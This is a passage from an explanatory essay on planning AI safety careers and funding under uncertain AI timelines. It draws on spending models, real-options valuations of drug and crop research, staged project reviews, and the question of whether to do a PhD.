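Forethought reaches different conclusions for people and for money. Researchers and policy specialists who already know the field can start at once, and Forethought thinks it plausible that they could reduce risk by at least 50% more if AI arrives early. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so little time, because new organisations must first hire and train people. Funders may therefore do more good if AI comes around 2035, when their money may have grown and they may be able to pay for large amounts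 of AI labour. The effective altruism movement, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by 2 to 6.

Funders may have reason to spend before 2035 even if they will have more leverage then. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded in 2022 that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. At the time, funders were spending at most 3%. In a follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (2022), Cook considered a funder who is nearly certain of the wrong forecast. Switching from a plan for medium timelines to one for short timelines improved the result by 40%, while the opposite correction improved it by 20%. With Cook's best guesses for the inputs, expecting AI too late is therefore a worse mistake than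 expecting it too early.

Some work, such as preventing coups that use AI, is meant to make the future better if humanity avoids a takeover. This work is more valuable when humanity is more likely to avoid the takeover, and Forethought thinks that is more likely if AI comes later. Forethought tentatively recommends that people doing this work focus on dates more than ten years away. Greenblatt says he has more sympathy for this counterargument than for any other, but he doubts that such work should make up a large share of the total or that it has more leverage on late dates. A student who wants to work on preventing coups could reasonably use an early multiplier below 1.2 and take the degree.

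### How much to trust a multiplier

The evidence for all of these multipliers is weak. Levin took his from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey. He writes that they are quite possibly "totally wrong" and that the arguments for higher figures seem about as good as those for lower ones. The importance shares come from one person in one conversation. Cotton-Barratt had eight estimates for one of his three ratios and five for each of the others. Multiplying the lowest estimates together gives 0.12 and the highest gives 153, so his formula could favour later work by a factor of eight or early work by a factor of about 150.

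Averaging several people's multipliers can also give an answer that depends only on how they phrased the question. Suppose a student thinks early work is equally likely to have three times or a third of the leverage of later work. The average of 3 and 1/3 is 1.67, which is above 1.2, so the student should skip the degree. But the same belief implies that later work is equally likely to have a third or three times the leverage of early work. That average is also 1.67, so by this calculation the student should clearly get the degree.

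The solution, as Cotton-Barratt notes, is to take the ratio of the averages rather than the average of the ratios. The student has to estimate how much the work would achieve on each date before comparing the dates.

| What the student thinks is equally likely | Average leverage, early | Average leverage, later | Effect of taking the degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 3 and later 1, or early 1/3 and later 1 | 1.67 | 1 | −10% |
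| Early 3 and later 1, or early 1 and later 3 | 2 | 2 | +5% |
| Early 1 and later 1/3, or early 1 and later 3 | 1 | 1.67 | +17% |

In the first row, the student knows what later work would achieve but is unsure about early work, perhaps because people might not listen to a newcomer before 2029. In the last row, the student is unsure about later work, which might arrive in a crowded field or just when governments finally want advice. The multipliers are 3 and 1/3 in all three rows, so the student couldn't tell which row applies from a survey that asked only for a ratio.

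## Long projects in stages and in a portfolio

A student who starts a degree can leave after a year. A funder usually pays for a few years of research, looks at the results and then decides whether to pay for more. The right to stop can make a long project worth starting even when nobody should commit to all of it at the start.

Suppose stage one of a project costs 1 unit and stage two costs 4. Finishing before the forecast event pays 10, and finishing after it pays nothing. Between the stages, the funder reviews the project's progress and the latest forecasts, and is equally likely to estimate a 70% or a 10% chance of finishing in time.

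| Chance of finishing in time, at the review | Expected payoff | Cost of stage two | Gain from continuing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 4 | +3 | Continue |
| 10% | 1 | 4 | −3 | Stop |

A funder who commits to both stages pays 5 units for an average 40% chance of receiving 10, and so loses 1 on average. A funder who can stop after stage one pays 1 and continues only if the outlook is good. That happens half the time, and continuing then gains 3 after the cost of stage two. The average gain is therefore 1.5, or 0.5 after the cost of stage one.

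At the review, the funder should ignore the unit already spent. Stage two costs 40% of the payoff, so it is worth paying for if the chance of finishing in time is above 40%. If the chance is 45% at the review, the funder should therefore continue, even though committing to the whole project at the start would have required a 50% chance.

These figures assume that the event doesn't come during stage one. If there is a 20% chance that it does, the funder gains the average of 1.5 only 80% of the time, and the project is worth 0.2. If the chance is above one in three, stage one isn't worth paying for.

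### The right to stop in drug and crop research

Economists call this right a real option, after the financial option that lets its holder buy a share later at a price agreed today. Schwartz (2001), in *Patents and R&D as Real Options*, valued a typical drug project that would take about ten years and $100 million to develop. The drug would then earn about $20 million a year until its patent expired in year 20. In each year of development, the project had a 7% chance of being ended by an event such as a rival winning the patent or a terrible side effect. This is the same hazard as in the earlier examples with a ten-year median.

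Schwartz simulated 100,000 futures in which the expected costs and sales drifted up and down, and let the company decide every three months whether to continue. The project was worth $13.4 million with the right to stop and $5.2 million without it. The company stopped in about 41% of the simulated futures, mostly within two years, when it had spent at most $20 million. The real share would be a little lower, because Schwartz reduced the simulated sales to allow for risk.

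A calculation using average costs and no uncertainty gave −$7.4 million, but the right to stop explains only $8.2 million of the difference. The rest comes mainly from uncertainty about costs. A project that costs less than expected also finishes early, so its product sells for longer under patent. This adds more value than an equally large overrun removes. Uncertain durations helped Benson-Tilsen's plan in the same way.

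The right to stop matters most for projects that are barely worth starting, as Schwartz found by changing the expected cost.

| Expected cost | Value with the right to stop | Value without it | Value of the right | Futures in which the company stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $32.8 million | $30.1 million | $2.8 million | 19% |
| $100 million | $13.3 million | $5.0 million | $8.3 million | 41% |
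| $120 million | $3.3 million | −$14.1 million | $17.4 million | 71% |

(The middle row comes from one run of the simulation, while the figures above average five.)

Investors can apply the same reasoning to whole companies. Kellogg and Charnes (2000) valued Agouron Pharmaceuticals as the sum of its drug projects in *Real-Options Valuation for a Biotechnology Company*. Besides stopping or continuing a project, a company may have the option to expand or delay it, according to *Intellectual Property Valuation in Biotechnology and Pharmaceuticals*, a guide from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

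*The real option value of multistage agricultural research for development* (Schiek, 2026) extends the method to research that nobody intends to sell. Its example is a genetically modified potato that resists late blight. Developing the potato takes four stages over ten years, and the first stage costs $531,000. In an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, the benefits minus the later costs are worth $509,000 today, which is less than the first stage costs, so a donor should refuse. If the donor can stop after any stage, the value rises to $614,000 and the donor should accept. The costs and durations come from a real project, but Schiek made up the benefits for illustration.

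Schiek's model assumes that a project's value changes gradually, so it leaves out any event that could suddenly end the benefits. If transformative AI would end them, and its arrival has a constant hazard rate and a median of ten years, the benefits' value today, before any costs, falls from $1.13 million to less than $400,000. That is less than the cost of stage one alone, so the project isn't worth starting, because the right to stop can't make a project worth more than its benefits.

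In the real project, a review allowed the American aid agency USAID to change the team and the target countries without giving up on the modified potato. USAID gave the work to Cornell University in 2010, but stage one failed. In 2015 the agency moved the contract to Michigan State University, which had a different approach to the research and planned to release the potato in Bangladesh and Indonesia instead of India, where opposition to modified crops was strong. Michigan State completed stage one in 2019.

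*A real options methodology for multi-stage project selection* (Belz, Eckhause and colleagues, 2025), a study of NASA's small-business research programme, cites evidence that staged funding generally improves results when funders drop weak projects. It also cites a warning that real-options methods may overestimate success. According to Schiek, few decision-makers outside universities have adopted these methods, largely because the mathematics is hard to follow. Many donors still have the option to stop funding a project, because they sign contracts for one to five years and can decline to renew them.

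### When the right to stop is worth little

Small changes to the two-stage example can remove most of the benefit.

| Change to the example | Commit to both stages | Keep the right to stop | Value of the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| The review shows 50% or 30% | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| The review shows 40% whatever happens | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Stage one costs 4 and stage two costs 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
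| Stopping costs an extra 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

If most of the spending comes early, stopping the project at the review saves little. If the remaining cost is 1, even a 10% chance of a payoff of 10 covers it. A project that must begin with an expensive building has this problem, unless the funder can first test the idea in a rented laboratory.

The review also has to produce new information. *Headroom Approach to Device Development* gives the example of a heart implant whose benefits experts disagree about. If the optimists are right, a health service could pay up to £12,000 for each device and still get good value. If the pessimists are right, the device does nothing for patients and adds to the cost of their care, so its value is −£3,000. With even odds, the average is £4,500, less than the £5,000 it costs to make each device. But a trial that settled the question would give the maker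 an even chance of a £7,000 margin, or £3,500 per device on average, before paying for the trial.

The same paper notes that the case for real options depends on uncertainty narrowing over time. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord thinks the uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is very unlikely to be resolved until it is upon us. He says this to warn governments against waiting for clearer forecasts, but it also weakens any plan that relies on a well-timed review.

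A review is useful only if it can bring news that could turn out good or bad, such as whether AI progress has slowed or whether the project's own technique works. AI not having arrived by then doesn't count, because that is true in every future where the review takes place, and the funder could have worked out the remaining odds in advance. In the example, the project breaks even only if the review separates the outlook into chances at least as far apart as 60% and 20%. Early experiments in a long biology project may provide enough information to do this, even if the AI forecast is still as uncertain as before.

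Stopping a project may also destroy something of value, because a research team that took years to assemble won't wait for the next grant. Schiek adds that researchers who are unsure of their long-term funding choose safe, modest aims they can achieve soon, so frequent reviews may discourage the ambitious work that the reviews are supposed to make possible. Schiek proposes that donors plan for the whole project, with a right to leave at agreed points. This would help only if researchers believed that a project on track would keep its funding.

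*To do a PhD or not to do a PhD* observes that much of the perceived benefit of a doctorate comes only at the end. Students who should leave often feel pressure to stay. Some of them may be right to finish, since a student with one year left can get the whole qualification for one more year of work. The best time to stop is early, before most of the work is done.

Reviews between stages can also delay a project. USAID awarded the contract for stage two a couple of years after Michigan State completed stage one. With a constant hazard and a ten-year median, a two-year gap between stages would reduce a project's expected payoff by 13%. A funder can avoid the gap by holding the review before stage one ends.

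### Switching between short-term and long-term plans

Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that it is easier to move from short-term plans to long-term ones than back. Someone with a short-term plan will have time to make a new one if AI turns out to be far away, but someone who is halfway through a ten-year plan when AI turns out to be close may have no time left to do anything else.

*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023) gives the 80,000 Hours adviser's calculation described earlier. In the comments, Lawsen makes a similar point about asymmetry. People who learn that AI is further away than they thought can still change their plans, but those who learn that it is closer only when it arrives are too late to switch. Lawsen also observes that leaving a doctorate is easier than starting one. A student with two years' warning can leave and take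 an urgent job, while someone in a job may need a year or more to find a place on a good doctoral programme. The first asymmetry is therefore strongest if AI arrives without much warning.

The main reply is that some work can't start late. Delaney accepts that building a community takes many years in sequence and that nobody can rush it at the end. In the comments on Lawsen's post, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours writes that 100 people working for one year achieve far less than ten people working for ten years. Ord called this property "serial depth" in 2014. Someone who discovers in 2035 that AI is still 20 years away can start a long project then, but they will have lost the years since 2026.

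Starting the slow project from the earlier examples five years late reduces its value by 1.3 units. Someone who can do only one thing at a time should therefore spend the first five years on short-term work if that work is worth more than 1.3 units.

Todd also estimated in 2023 that a year spent building the AI safety community could be worth 3 to 10 times as much as a year of the same work a decade later, because the community grows. He offered this as a reason for urgency. But this kind of work produces results slowly, so it can be urgent to start a project even if its results are a decade away. People who agree that time is short may still disagree about whether to write a safety rule this year or train students.

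Funding can help resolve the conflict. In the two-stage example, stage one takes a fifth of the total cost. A funder who expects AI soon can spend most of the budget on quick work and still pay a small team to begin the steps of a slow project that have to happen in order. If AI then looks further away, the funder can expand the team without having lost those years. An individual can't do this as easily, because a commitment such as a doctorate can't be scaled down to a fifth of its size.

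### What a group should fund

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* advises individuals to weight each possible AGI arrival date by its probability and choose the single plan with the most expected impact. Readers who dislike the risk of achieving nothing can look for a plan that does some good whenever AGI arrives. For example, some research that can start now is also good preparation for longer-term research.

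A group can follow several plans at once. Delaney suggests that people at leading AI companies and in key government posts should focus on very early dates, while school pupils should focus on later ones, even if they all believe the same forecast. A pupil can contribute little before 2028, and so loses little by preparing for 2040. On balance, Delaney thinks the group should perhaps plan around the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving, which is early 2029 in Kokotajlo's forecast. Delaney calls this very simplistic, and it again reduces a broad forecast to one date.

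Ord thinks that people working on the AI transition probably underrate work that takes five or more years to produce results, such as founding a research field or rising to senior roles in government. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe told him he was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what that meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice. Ord wants the world to do more to prepare for AI arriving early, but suspects that people already working on AI risk may be betting on it.

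A group can have good reason to fund slow projects even if quick ones are better on average. Suppose a funder has ten equal grants. The best quick project is worth 10 units, the next 9, and so on down to 1. Without the event, the best slow project would be worth 15 units, the next 12.5, and so on in steps of 2.5. The slow projects' expected values depend on the chance that the event hasn't happened when they deliver. For simplicity, assume the quick projects' values stay the same whatever that chance is.

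| Chance of no event before the slow projects deliver | Expected value of the best slow project | Quick projects to fund | Slow projects to fund | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9 | 6 | 4 | 72 |
| 40% | 6 | 7 | 3 | 64 |
| 20% | 3 | 8 | 2 | 57.5 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 9 | 1 | 55.5 |
| 5% | 0.75 | 10 | 0 | 55 |

In the 40% row, the quick projects that get funding are worth 7 units on average and the slow ones 5. Funding ten quick projects would still be a mistake, because the last three are worth only 3, 2 and 1, while the best three slow projects are worth 6, 5 and 4. This is due to diminishing returns, where each extra grant to the same kind of work achieves less than the one before. Even a funder who cares only about the expected total, and not about risk, should therefore divide the money between quick and slow projects.

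Now suppose ten separate donors make one grant each. If each donor knows only that quick projects are better on average, all ten will fund quick projects, and the last grant will add 1 unit instead of 6. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks philanthropy makes this mistake with human intelligence amplification. People can't study every field, so they reasonably concentrate on the one they believe matters most. But they don't check where everyone else's money and talent are going, and nobody has written that down in one place. He argues that the slow field therefore ends up short of resources, even if people are right that AI is coming soon.

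He asks whether readers would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to accelerate intelligence amplification. If each doubling of work adds about the same chance of success, as Cotton-Barratt assumes, the third person in a field adds 1,000 times as much as the 3,000th person in an equally important field. If a doubling in the smaller field were worth only a hundredth as much, the third person would still add ten times as much.

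That comparison fails if a field needs a minimum size to achieve anything. A field with three workers may be good value, or it may be too small to be useful. Suppose that fewer than three slow projects would produce no result, perhaps because they share an expensive laboratory. At a 20% chance of no event, three slow projects are worth 7.5 units together, more than the 6 units from the three weakest quick ones. At 10%, they are worth 3.75 units, and the funder should leave them out.

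Nobody in this debate has measured the current mix of projects. Ord says it is hard to know everything that people are working on, and Delaney suggests counting how much effort the AI safety community puts into different arrival dates. Until someone measures it, the arguments show only that slow work could be underfunded.

### Doctorates and the overall mix

Tristan Cook, who also worked on the spending models described earlier, objected that Lawsen's emphasis on personal fit can't be the whole answer. He argued that if AI is likely to arrive sooner, fewer people should probably do doctorates, and he feared that the post would push too many people towards them.

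Both may be right, because a change that leaves most individual decisions the same can still have a large effect on the total. The change in Metaculus's forecast for the harder AI milestone between June and October 2026 raised the break-even multiplier for a six-year doctorate from 1.9 to 2.5. If doctorates would multiply the later impact of 100 students by amounts spread evenly between 1 and 4, 70 of them should do a doctorate under the June forecast and 50 under the October forecast. The decision stays the same for 80 of the 100 students, but the number of doctorates falls by more than a quarter.

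Todd wanted a larger shift. He described someone who gives equal chances to AI arriving within ten years, in the medium term, or later. He thought it might be best for people to split their effort roughly 70%, 15% and 15% between these cases, which still leaves 30% for cases in which AI takes more than ten years. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption, this split implies that work on early AI has almost five times the leverage of work on either other case. Lawsen replied, much as Ord had argued in 2014, that people can aim their work better when AI is close. Experienced researchers may also achieve more as the field grows, because they will have more junior people to guide. Todd agreed that work could become more valuable for such reasons.

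Lawsen's deeper disagreement with Cook is about who should decide what work people do. Lawsen doubts that a community should first fix how many people do each kind of work and then fill the places. Fit matters a lot, and a central plan could easily send someone into a doctorate that doesn't suit them. People can instead decide for themselves while taking account of what others are doing. A student choosing between two equally suitable paths would benefit from knowing that one has 3,000 people on it and the other has three.
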